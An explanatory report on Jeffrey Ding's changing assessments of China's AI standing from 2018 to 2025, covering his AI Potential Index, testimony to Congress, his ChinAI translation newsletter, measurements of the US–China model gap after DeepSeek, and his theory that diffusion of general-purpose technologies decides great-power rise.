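# Jeffrey Ding's changing assessments of China's standing in AI, 2018–2025

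## Who is Jeffrey Ding, and what is the ChinAI newsletter?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies shift economic power between countries. Since 2018 he has published assessments of China's standing in artificial intelligence (AI). He also runs ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. His way of measuring a country's standing has changed a great deal. He began with an index of national capability and later argued that what counts is how widely a country uses a technology. He has hardly changed his view that the United States leads and that Western observers overrate China.

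### Career and setting

Ding graduated from the University of Iowa in 2016, went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and completed his doctorate there in 2021. As a doctoral student he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied the long-term risks of powerful technologies, and led the China research in its AI governance group. He then took up a fellowship at Stanford while still a student. By 2023 he was an assistant professor at George Washington University.

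Ding entered the field at a time of alarm about Chinese AI. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had issued a national AI plan. It called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some parts of the field by 2025, and be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people in Washington and the press took the plan as China's entry into a race. *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists four common beliefs of the time: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that the state runs the whole effort from the top, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses the ethics or safety of AI.

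Ding disputed all four in his first major publication, the 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. According to GovAI's summary page, the report compared the plan with China's earlier science and technology programmes, and compared the inputs AI development needs, such as hardware, data and trained scientists. It also introduced the AI Potential Index (AIPI), Ding's estimate, from 0 to 100, of a country's share of the world's total AI capability.

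Congress then began to call on him. Ding, in *public engagement*, a page of his website, lists three appearances, two of them before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress set up to study relations with China. They belong to this sequence of works:

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, report | China's AI strategy, with the AIPI |
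| 7 June 2019 | Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | China's pursuit of AI, new materials and new energy |
| 24 February 2023 | Testimony to the same commission | How China educates and trains its workforce |
| 2023 | "The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power", article in the *Review of International Political Economy* | The gap between what China invents and what it adopts |
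| June 2023 | "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", in *Foreign Affairs*, with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao | China's large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and process language |
| 19 September 2023 | Testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | AI, national security and economic competition |
| 2024 | *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, book | Past industrial revolutions and the countries that gained from them |

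### The terms

From 2023 on, Ding's work rests on a distinction between innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt advances across its economy, wherever they were first made. A laboratory adds to innovation capacity when it trains a record-breaking model, while diffusion capacity grows when a furniture maker in a provincial town starts using such a model to plan its orders.

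Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity often rise together, since the country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it, but one can lag behind the other. Ding (2023) argued in his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that China has what he called a "diffusion deficit", meaning that its diffusion capacity trails well behind its innovation capacity. Ding told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation, that digital technologies still spread very slowly outside Beijing, the coast and the other developed clusters, and that Chinese businesses lagged even in their use of computers.

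In the testimony, Ding told the senators that he was talking about economic competition, meaning which country can turn a technology into sustained growth. He allowed that it may be right to look at innovation first when considering national prestige, control over supply chains or military power. A reader who cares mainly about weapons could therefore accept everything Ding says about diffusion and still worry about Chinese innovation.

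Ding thinks the distinction matters so much for AI because of the third term, general-purpose technology. Such a technology improves over time and finds uses across the whole economy, and electricity is the standard example. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, adds another criterion that economists use. The technology brings its benefits only when other industries develop their own inventions to go with it. Electricity raised productivity once engineers had improved power generation, factory owners had rearranged their factories and manufacturers had developed refrigerators and washing machines. If AI is a general-purpose technology, most of the gain lies in thousands of such adaptations, and being first with the underlying invention secures only part of it.

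### A newsletter of translations

Ding started ChinAI in 2018. He had published ten issues by May of that year and more than 70 by the time he spoke at a London conference in 2019. He describes the schedule as "(sometimes) weekly". A typical issue features one article. Ding explains where it comes from, lists the points he found most useful and links to a full translation, which he labels informal and unofficial. All subscribers get the same content, and they can choose to pay as a kind of tip. The newsletter passed 10,000 subscribers in 2022 and has since passed 17,000.

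In his description of the newsletter, Ding writes that while foreign correspondents and China specialists are useful, on many questions "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". They write in Chinese for each other, so he translates government documents, think-tank papers, newspaper reports and what the Chinese call "self-media", the accounts that individuals and small teams run on platforms such as WeChat.

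After a year of this work, Ding described what he had learned in an article that the technology site TechNode republished in April 2019. His first lesson concerned a language asymmetry. Chinese outlets translated and analysed breakthroughs from Western laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as opinion pieces by prominent researchers, within a day or two. Western outlets did nothing comparable for Chinese work. Ding's evidence is the speed of a handful of Chinese technology outlets, and he did not measure what readers on either side know. But the claim is plausible, since the field's main papers appear in English, and it was the reason for the newsletter.

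The second lesson was that Western observers "consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities". Ding blamed this partly on sensational journalism and interest groups, and partly on ignorance of what engineers in Chinese companies were doing. His best example was Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. While journalists were writing that China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI, Li Guofei, a well-regarded figure among Chinese investors, interviewed Tencent insiders and published a much less flattering account. He reported that departments treated customer data as private property. The team running WeChat's advertising algorithms was in a different department from WeChat and could not use the WeChat team's data. Very few engineers worked full time on improving algorithms.

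Ding used the Tencent story to counter inflated estimates of capability. It is equally a story about adoption, because Tencent had trouble using AI internally despite having money, engineers and an enormous amount of data. Ding had not yet published anything on the diffusion deficit, but material for it was already appearing in the newsletter.

Other lessons from that first year were evidence against the idea of a race between two national teams. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing did essential work for Microsoft, but it had also trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom had gone on to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and other large Chinese firms. That made it hard to classify the laboratory as either American or Chinese capability. On ethics, Ding pointed to a Chinese research centre that had checked how transparent the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps were, and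 to Zhou Zhihua, a leading computer scientist at Nanjing University, who had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. But Ding also reported that the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii were involved in the Chinese state's mass surveillance of the Xinjiang region.

### From white papers to everyday use

ChinAI came to rely less on white papers and research reports. "This newsletter used to be built on white papers and research reports," Ding wrote in the 2025 issue *New-type AI Storage Research Report*, adding that he had not gone deeply into one for more than a year. The change was already visible in 2022, when he picked his four favourite issues of the past year for the newsletter's fourth anniversary (ChinAI #184). One was a white paper on China's computing power. The others were a collection of jokes about AI failures (#144), the story of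 an AI system that went viral because its designers had specified its goal badly (#148), and a portrait of an online group whose members wanted to depend less on technology (#157). The anniversary issue's featured translation was about programmers who find themselves unwanted at 35.

The newsletter also began to cover business use. Later in 2022 Ding ran an issue titled "China's Hugging Face?" (#199), after the American company that hosts a large public library of AI models. In the late summer of 2023 he translated a report on an app that made flattering portraits from 21 photographs of the user's face (#234), a survey of doctors' views on large language models (#235) and an article on why companies were not using those models (#236). Users took up a larger share of the newsletter but did not displace its other subjects. These three were among seven issues published between 7 August and 25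 September 2023, and the other four covered the origins of China's large models, American limits on investment, safety tests and the machines that make advanced chips.

Ding drew on issue #236, "The LLM Implementation Gap" (LLM means large language model), in his testimony and later in an essay. The original article came from Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet. Zhang (2023), in *Midfield contest between large models*, cited press reports that China had released 130 large models by July 2023, more than the United States, and observed that many companies did not really use them. Wang Feng, who runs a marketing business, told Zhang why. A general model asked how to choose tea leaves gives general advice that does not help a customer decide. A firm like Wang's could not train a model from scratch, so he decided to adapt an existing one with the company's own expertise. His team then could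 not tell which model to start from, because testing them all against each other would have taken too much labour.

No national index contains this kind of detail, which is the best argument for Ding's method, but the same article also shows how much care the method needs. Zhang wrote it on 6 September 2023, six days after the first eight Chinese products had cleared the government's process for public release. Zhang named government policy as the main reason companies held back, and said their enthusiasm was very high, higher than consumers'. When Ding quoted the passage in November 2024 as evidence of a continuing gap, he stopped just before both points. He also quoted the heading as an "impassable chasm", although his own full translation says "the gap". By then the article was fourteen months old, and the policy obstacle had already begun to ease when Zhang wrote it.

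Zhang's article also has a commercial slant. Well over half of it is an admiring account of Qianfan, a Baidu service that lets companies choose among 42 models and adapt them. Baidu was selling a product to fix the problem Wang Feng describes. It also reported more than 10,000 active companies on the service, which seems at odds with the claim that industry was not using large models. Neither the anecdote nor Baidu's count shows what share of Chinese firms had adopted the technology or how they compared with American firms.

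### One reader's selection

Ding chooses what goes into the newsletter and is open about how he does it. In the summer of 2026, in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, he was still introducing his regular round-ups as ten articles that "caught my eye". He prefers what he calls "slow news" and topics too dull to attract much attention. This protects the newsletter from hype, but it does not make the selection representative of Chinese opinion, let alone of Chinese companies. A writer who believes that outsiders overrate China will tend to notice articles in which Chinese insiders complain. For the same reason, it is unclear from the newsletter's drift toward everyday use whether Ding became interested in diffusion because of what he read, or chose what to read because he was already interested in it.

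In ChinAI #184, Ding worried that newsletters with a single, often male, voice can do harm if they grow too big, because the aim is a wider range of views on China's AI. Publishing full translations is a partial remedy, since anyone who reads English can check his summaries against them, as the case of #236 shows. His annual reviews are another. He published his review of the newsletter's seventh year in March 2025. In his review of the eighth, in April 2026, he listed eight things he had learned about China's AI over the previous twelve months.

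Ding used the newsletter to support only one sentence of his testimony to the Senate committee. He cited issues #199 and #236 for the claim that China "still faces a large 'implementation gap'" in making language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses, and he called the research behind it preliminary. He compared China and the United States using international indexes, surveys of cloud computing and counts of universities.

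## How far behind did Ding say China was, and was he right?

Between 2018 and 2023, Ding described China's position first as a share of the world's AI capability, then through a set of separate comparisons, and finally as a lag in years. All three assessments put the United States ahead, which evidence up to December 2026 supports. The lag in years was the most specific, but it was out of date within a year.

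### An index of potential

In the 2018 GovAI report, Ding built the AIPI from four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and companies. He picked eight proxies, figures that stand in for something harder to measure, and expressed each as a share of the world total.

| Driver | Proxy | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Funding for makers of FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
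| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Companies | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Companies | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Companies | Funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight:

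China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) ÷ 4 ≈ 33

That is the whole basis for his finding that China had about half of America's AI capability.

The data row is the weakest. Ding had forecasts of China's share of the world's data but could not find matching American figures, so he used mobile users instead. His American total of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions, not people. Subscriptions are also a poor guide to how much useful data a company holds.

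This matters because many people in 2018 thought data would decide the contest. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called data the "primary means of production" and expected China's lead there to outweigh its other weaknesses. Ding used the index to work out how important data would have to be for Qi Lu to be right. He multiplied the data score by a factor x, divided the other three scores by x, and looked for the value at which the two countries drew level:

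20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

Here 48.5 and 124.6 are the sums of the other three drivers for China and the United States. The equation reduces to 14.5x² = 76.1, so x is about 2.29. Data's weight is multiplied by x and the other drivers' weights are divided by x, so data has x² times the weight of each other driver, or about 5.2 times. Ding's conclusion of "over four times" is therefore correct, though he apparently rounded 2.29 down to 2 before combining the two steps.

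The test turns a vague claim about data into a number that a reader can accept or reject, but that number is only as reliable as the mobile-phone proxy. Ding also cited a forecast that China would hold 30% of the world's data by 2030. Using 30% instead of 20%, with the American figure unchanged, lowers the required weight from 5.2 to about three.

China's score for companies is just as shaky, because it depends heavily on one exceptional year. In 2017 Chinese start-ups took 48% of the world's start-up funding for AI, up from 11.3% the year before. Without that measure, China's AIPI falls from 17 to about 14, while the American score stays near 33. Ding also cited two estimates of China's share of total world investment. He used the lower one, 6.6%; the higher one, 33%, would have raised China's AIPI to about 19. So reasonable choices among the figures in Ding's report put China at between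 two-fifths and three-fifths of the American level.

Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to focus more on relative sizes than on the specific numbers. He weighted the drivers equally because experts disagreed about which mattered most. He could include only proxies with reliable data for both countries, and he had no way to quantify exceptional researchers or the quality of data. The index also barely measures the use of AI, a limit that became important to his later work. It covers chips, experts, papers, firms and money, but a country could double the number of hospitals and factories using AI without changing its score.

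### Three comparisons in place of one score

Ding dropped the single number the following year. In his June 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he compared the two countries by research inputs and outputs, by layer of the AI industry, and by subfield. He still found that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States. This was a better method for a field in which a country can be strong in face recognition and weak in chips. It also made his conclusion harder to check, because the three comparisons had no weights and combining them was a matter of judgment.

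Ding testified that the United States dominated open-source AI software, which includes the frameworks that engineers use to build and train models. China has since taken the lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but these are different from the software Ding was describing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it about three months behind Kimi.

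Software and weights are different, though. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applied a stricter definition, which none of sixteen notable open releases met. A Chinese company can lead in downloadable models while building them with American frameworks. In July 2025 China was still relying on its large technology companies to develop domestic frameworks, according to MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China. Ding's claim about software therefore still holds despite China's lead in weights, but it was wrong to read it as a forecast that open AI in general would stay American.

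### "Years, not months"

Ding gave his third answer in June 2023, when AI executives were warning Congress that regulation would slow American companies and let China get ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China was in no position to surge, and that in large language models it was "years, not months" behind its international competitors.

The claim rested on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who thought Chinese models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and on a review of disappointing products. It was not based on a measurement of the gap. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, impressed the press because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its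 rival to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users later found that it struggled with basic arithmetic.

The article also explained why the gap should persist:

- **Chips.** Chinese manufacturers were several generations behind. Ding and Xiao had found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese ones. The United States had introduced export controls in October 2022, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although Chinese laboratories could still legally rent American chips through cloud services.
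- **Censorship.** Developers cannot control precisely what a language model will write, so a company that fears punishment has to block far more than the censors require. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.
- **Regulation.** Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, a hard thing to do with text collected from the whole web.
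- **Dependence on foreign research.** Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted methods published abroad. The authors compared them to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream.

Ding repeated "years, not months" to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that September, and also cited a shortage of high-quality Chinese text for training. He advised the senators to "keep calm" because his research suggested the American lead "should endure".

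### DeepSeek and the measured gap

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full version, o1, in December. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into a single score, gives o1-preview 135 points, R1 139 and o1 142. R1 therefore scored higher than an American model released four months earlier and slightly lower than one released the month before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis that put R1's cost at a thirtieth of o1's.

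Epoch has measured the gap more systematically. For each day, it calculates how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. Throughout that period, the most capable model available was American. In December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

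Most later measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. This is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
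| Raschka, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 at release and closed models | 130 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, on tests of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

These figures depend a good deal on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth.

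Analysts also disagree about the trend. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used a different index and found that the gap was widest just before R1, when DeepSeek-V3 was almost ten months behind, and had since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, new models arrive in jumps, so an analyst must choose whether to compare the trailing model with the next American model above it, the one below it, or a smooth line through them all. All these measurements cover only released models, and a laboratory may have had a better one in private for months.

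These disputes hardly matter for Ding's claim, because even the highest estimate of the gap since R1 is ten months. He was right that the United States leads, but by 2025 his estimate of its lead was too large.

### Was the lag already wrong in 2023?

China might have been years behind in June 2023 and closed the gap afterwards. If so, Ding and his co-authors described the moment correctly but misjudged what would follow. Epoch's daily series cannot settle this because its data start in January 2023. On the day the article appeared, it could not have shown a lag of more than five months, even if China was much further behind.

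A more useful measure is how long China took to match the best American model of the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. If Chinese laboratories were two or three years behind, they should have matched it between March 2025 and March 2026. By Epoch's scores, a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024, after 14 months. That gap could loosely be called "years", but it is about half of what the Chinese researchers had estimated.

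Evidence from 2023 itself is mixed. Scientific American, reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, wrote that the leading Chinese models were nearly 20 percentage points behind the top American one on a widely used test that year, which supports Ding. It also wrote that the American lead in quality had since disappeared. That goes further than Epoch's results do, perhaps because a single test no longer distinguishes between models once they all do well on it.

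At the time, Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist in Chinese technology, gave senators a different assessment. She cited a detailed July 2023 study that described the top Chinese models as "not far behind" the best Western ones, and argued that China did not need to be at the cutting edge to win. In November 2023, the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B. Epoch gives it about the same score as GPT-3.5 Turbo, from a line of models that was then a year old. The margins of error are wide and Epoch tested later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the comparison points to a lag of about one year rather than two or three.

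Most likely, a large gap existed in June 2023, but it was already closer to one year than to three, and it then shrank to months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a similar history, with earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months and a more recent gap of roughly two or three months. The Foreign Affairs article acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but Ding left less room for that possibility in his Senate testimony three months later.

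### What happened to the reasons

The chip shortage was real and has lasted. Ding's 2018 index, the AIPI, put China furthest behind in hardware, at an eighth of the American score, and that assessment has held up. MERICS found in 2025 that Chinese AI chips still did not match Nvidia's, even as Chinese models were closing in on American ones. A later essay in Foreign Affairs put American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' at around 10%.

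But a shortage of chips did not keep Chinese models years behind. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a fifth of the computation that GPT-4 had needed, and R1 was much better. Methods had improved for everyone in the two years between them, so this does not prove that chips are unimportant. A laboratory with more chips can still train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. A follower can reach last year's level with far less hardware than the leader used, though, and Ding and his co-authors had treated the shortage as if it fixed the length of the lag. Export controls also cover only part of what a developer needs. MERICS points out that they do not reach machine-learning frameworks, which are open source.

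The argument from China's dependence on foreign research had the same flaw. Dependence is a good reason to expect China to stay behind, and the history of R1 fits it, since OpenAI introduced reasoning models and DeepSeek followed. But a follower can stay very close to the leader, so dependence doesn't imply a gap of years.

Censorship turned out to matter less for capability than the article suggested. It limits what a chatbot may discuss, which is a serious burden for a company selling to the Chinese public, but it did not stop DeepSeek from building a model that did well on reasoning tests. Outsiders could even undo some of it. The American search company Perplexity offered a version of R1 further trained to remove the censorship.

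Ding himself mentioned that example in May 2026, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was criticising a paper by the American AI company Anthropic that set out two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with China neck and neck. Ding attacked the assumption that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China will beat the United States at adopting them across its economy and armed forces. He did not argue that China was too far behind for the second scenario to be likely.

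Ding did not return to his "years, not months" claim in that issue, although he faulted Anthropic for dogmatism and praised authors who are "open to updated assumptions and disconfirmatory evidence". R1 was evidence against that claim, and he should have given readers a revised figure. But by then his case against overrating China depended on how slowly a country puts new technology to use, and a three-month gap between the best models does little to weaken that case.

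## Why did Ding turn from capability to diffusion?

Ding turned to diffusion for two reasons. His doctoral research on past industrial revolutions convinced him that countries rise by spreading new technologies widely, wherever they were invented. The Chinese articles he translated for ChinAI also described companies that struggled to put AI to use.

### How a technology shifts power

Scholars of international relations usually explain a country's rise by its dominance of a few new, fast-growing industries. In this theory, called leading-sector theory, the country's companies bring out a product first, export it and make monopoly profits until foreign companies learn to copy it. They reinvest the profits, which leads to growth. In an interview with the news magazine The Wire China, Ding compared this to treating a country as a company that has a new iPhone and a brief window before rivals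 bring out their own smartphones.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding proposes a slower process:

1. A general-purpose technology appears. At first nobody knows which uses will matter most. People first used electricity mainly for lighting, but it raised productivity most when it later reached factories.
2. Decades pass before productivity rises much, because other industries have to adapt. Factory owners who switched to electricity, for instance, had to do away with the shafts and belts that carried power from one steam engine to every machine.
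3. The country that spreads the technology through the most industries gains the most. Its productivity grows faster than its rivals' for a long time, even if the key inventions were foreign.
4. Skill infrastructure decides which country that is. This is Ding's term for the education and training that give a country many ordinary engineers able to apply the technology. Mechanisation needed mechanical engineers, electrification needed electrical engineers, and computers needed software engineers.

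Ding told The Wire China that income, competition and common technical standards matter as well as skills, and that he concentrated on skills partly because they affect everything else. His example is Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong province and runs a warehouse for a logistics company that Alibaba controls. Yuan has become an expert in managing automation, but Ding's 2018 index did not count people like him.

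### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three periods. He told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking how technology contributed to Britain's rise as a great power, if it played the driving role. He said he was not offering a complete explanation of that rise.

A leading-sector theorist would attribute Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, to its dominance in cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry. Ding credits cheap iron and the machines British firms made from it, which spread gradually through the whole economy. He relies on economic historians who found that Britain's advantage over France and the Netherlands lay more in the technical literacy of its ordinary machinists than in inventors like James Watt. This is the hardest case to judge because both theories predict that Britain would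 lead, so the argument depends on when productivity rose and in which industries.

The theories diverge more clearly in the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914. Germany excelled in chemicals, so by leading-sector theory it should have displaced Britain. Instead the United States overtook Britain in productivity, although American science was far from the research frontier. Ding attributes this to interchangeable parts. New machine tools let manufacturers cut wood and metal so precisely that the owner of a broken rifle could replace one part instead of the whole rifle. American firms applied the method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast (*Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*), Ding partly credited the land-grant universities, which taught practical mechanical engineering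 all over the country.

Ding's best evidence is Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japanese companies won dominant shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, so according to leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its productivity reached about 90% of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding found that Japanese businesses had been much slower to adopt computers than American ones. Japan had built centres of excellence at certain universities but trained too few software engineers, and it was relatively closed to foreign talent. Ding acknowledged to Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to the stall, so the case is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for his own.

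### The Soviet precedent

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, first released in 2023, Ding (2024) turned from why countries rise to how analysts misjudge them. His historical example is the Soviet Union, which looked formidable by the usual measures of innovation capacity. It spent huge sums on research, had more doctorates in science and engineering than its rivals, and achieved successes such as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But its planned economy had few channels for spreading new methods from laboratories to ordinary enterprises, a weakness that Ding notes a CIA report had identified in 1969. The Soviet economy never adopted computers on a large scale, and its productivity stagnated.

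Ding told Schneider that this led "ultimately" to the Soviet collapse, but a comparison of research and adoption can't establish that. His argument about China depends only on the narrower claim that analysts who counted scientists and research budgets overestimated the Soviet Union.

### The numbers on China

To see whether China had the same problem, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the indicators into two groups. The quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies counted as innovation capacity, while links between universities and businesses counted as diffusion capacity. He then averaged each country's rank within each group. The table combines the results with the other comparisons in his Senate testimony of September 2023.

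| Measure | Date of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank on the ICT Development Index, for access to and use of information and communications technologies | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
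| Universities with at least one author at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

China ranked two places behind the United States on innovation and 20 places behind on diffusion. The United States also ranked 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so some drop is normal for a country with excellent laboratories, but China's drop of 33 places was more than twice as large.

Part of that difference may reflect the sorting rather than China's businesses. A country of 1.4 billion people can have three superb universities and three companies with enormous research budgets even if the rest are mediocre, but a populous middle-income country scores lower on measures of how many people and firms use a technology. Ding would answer that this is his point, since excellence at the top is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. But the split then partly measures average income. Ding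 told The Wire China that one of the simpler explanations for slow adoption in China is that poorer firms, especially in inland provinces, have less to spend on software and cloud services. If so, the deficit should shrink as China grows richer, whatever happens to its training of engineers.

Ding uses the university figures to represent the teaching of ordinary engineers, but they are based on research, so they exclude a college that trains hundreds of competent programmers and publishes nothing. The totals also vary. In the interview with Schneider, Ding gave about 100 Chinese universities and 400 American ones for what sounds like the same test. The American lead is four to one by those totals and more than five to one by the others.

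His evidence on education is more direct. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his February 2023 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding (2023) reported that China had met its targets for research spending more consistently than its targets for education. In 2018 it spent a smaller share of national income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, while far outspending all four on research.

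The age of the figures is a bigger problem than the sorting, because none in the table is later than 2021. Yet in September 2024 Ding wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* that China "today faces a diffusion deficit". In November he used the 2017 rank and the 2018 cloud figures again in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. The table's figures are good evidence of a gap before ChatGPT existed, but they cannot show whether the gap has lasted.

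The November essay also explains why Chinese firms were slow to move to the cloud, one of the main ways businesses get access to AI. Rules that keep data inside China, along with internet censorship, cut small firms off from foreign services. Large state-owned companies hesitated to put their data on anyone else's servers. There is little comparative evidence on AI itself. Ding acknowledged that the implementation gap is not unique to China and cited a 2024 survey in which only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT daily, but the six countries surveyed did not include China.

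Ding described a more direct measure to Schneider: the time from when 1% of an early-adopting industry uses a technology to when the median industry reaches 50%. Researchers have measured this for electricity and computers. Ding called it "hard work" and used the published indexes for China instead.

### Objections from four reviews

In October 2025, the journal *Asia Policy* published *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of four reviews of the book with a response from Ding. The roundtable is largely favourable. All the reviewers accept that adoption deserves more attention, and their objections concern what else the theory can explain.

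Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that the theory is useful only in hindsight, because policymakers cannot know which technologies to spread unless they can tell in advance which are general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can spot them early, for example by counting how many fields of technology appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. By such tests, AI looks like a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. But Ding's own research shows that early enthusiasm is a poor guide. He has quoted an American official who in 2003 described the potential of nanotechnology as having "near biblical proportions".

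Drezner also doubts that politicians will act on a theory whose benefits take decades to appear. Ding pointed to the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chipmaking, as the right kind of long-term investment. He added that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he wrote, his job was to find the answer, and it was up to leaders to use it.

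The reviewers' criticism of how the book treats politics is more fundamental. Drezner calls it "devoid of politics" because it leaves out who wins and loses when a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, want Ding to specify in advance which institutions make skill infrastructure effective, instead of inferring them from success. Ding conceded that he had not done so. He wrote that these institutions still broaden engineering knowledge, though their form has changed from the night lectures of Britain's mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees. But if an institution counts as skill infrastructure because it broadened engineering knowledge, an analyst can still recognise it only after it has worked.

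Ding hypothesised that decentralised systems may respond faster when a technology changes the skills employers need, and may be better at supporting policies whose benefits are spread over many industries, with no single industry to lobby for them. The hypothesis is testable, and it makes his view of China less one-sided. He told The Wire China that the country's gradual shift of science policy to provincial and local governments helps diffusion, while Beijing's recent attempts to manage technology companies could hamper it.

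Wei and Solingen also ask how far a country controls its own adoption when it depends on foreign suppliers, platforms and technical standards. Ding's response does not address this question. The omission is serious in China's case, because export controls restrict the chips that businesses need to run AI as well as those that laboratories need to train it.

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, disputes the Japanese case. He argues that Japan, with far fewer people than the United States, would have needed much higher output per person to become the larger economy, and that it then failed to reform its economy. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of its output per person. Ding answered that he defines a great power by economic size and efficiency together. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had about 71% of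 America's total output and 85% of its output per person. China now has around 65% of America's total output and is much further behind in efficiency than Japan was, so it has further to go by this measure.

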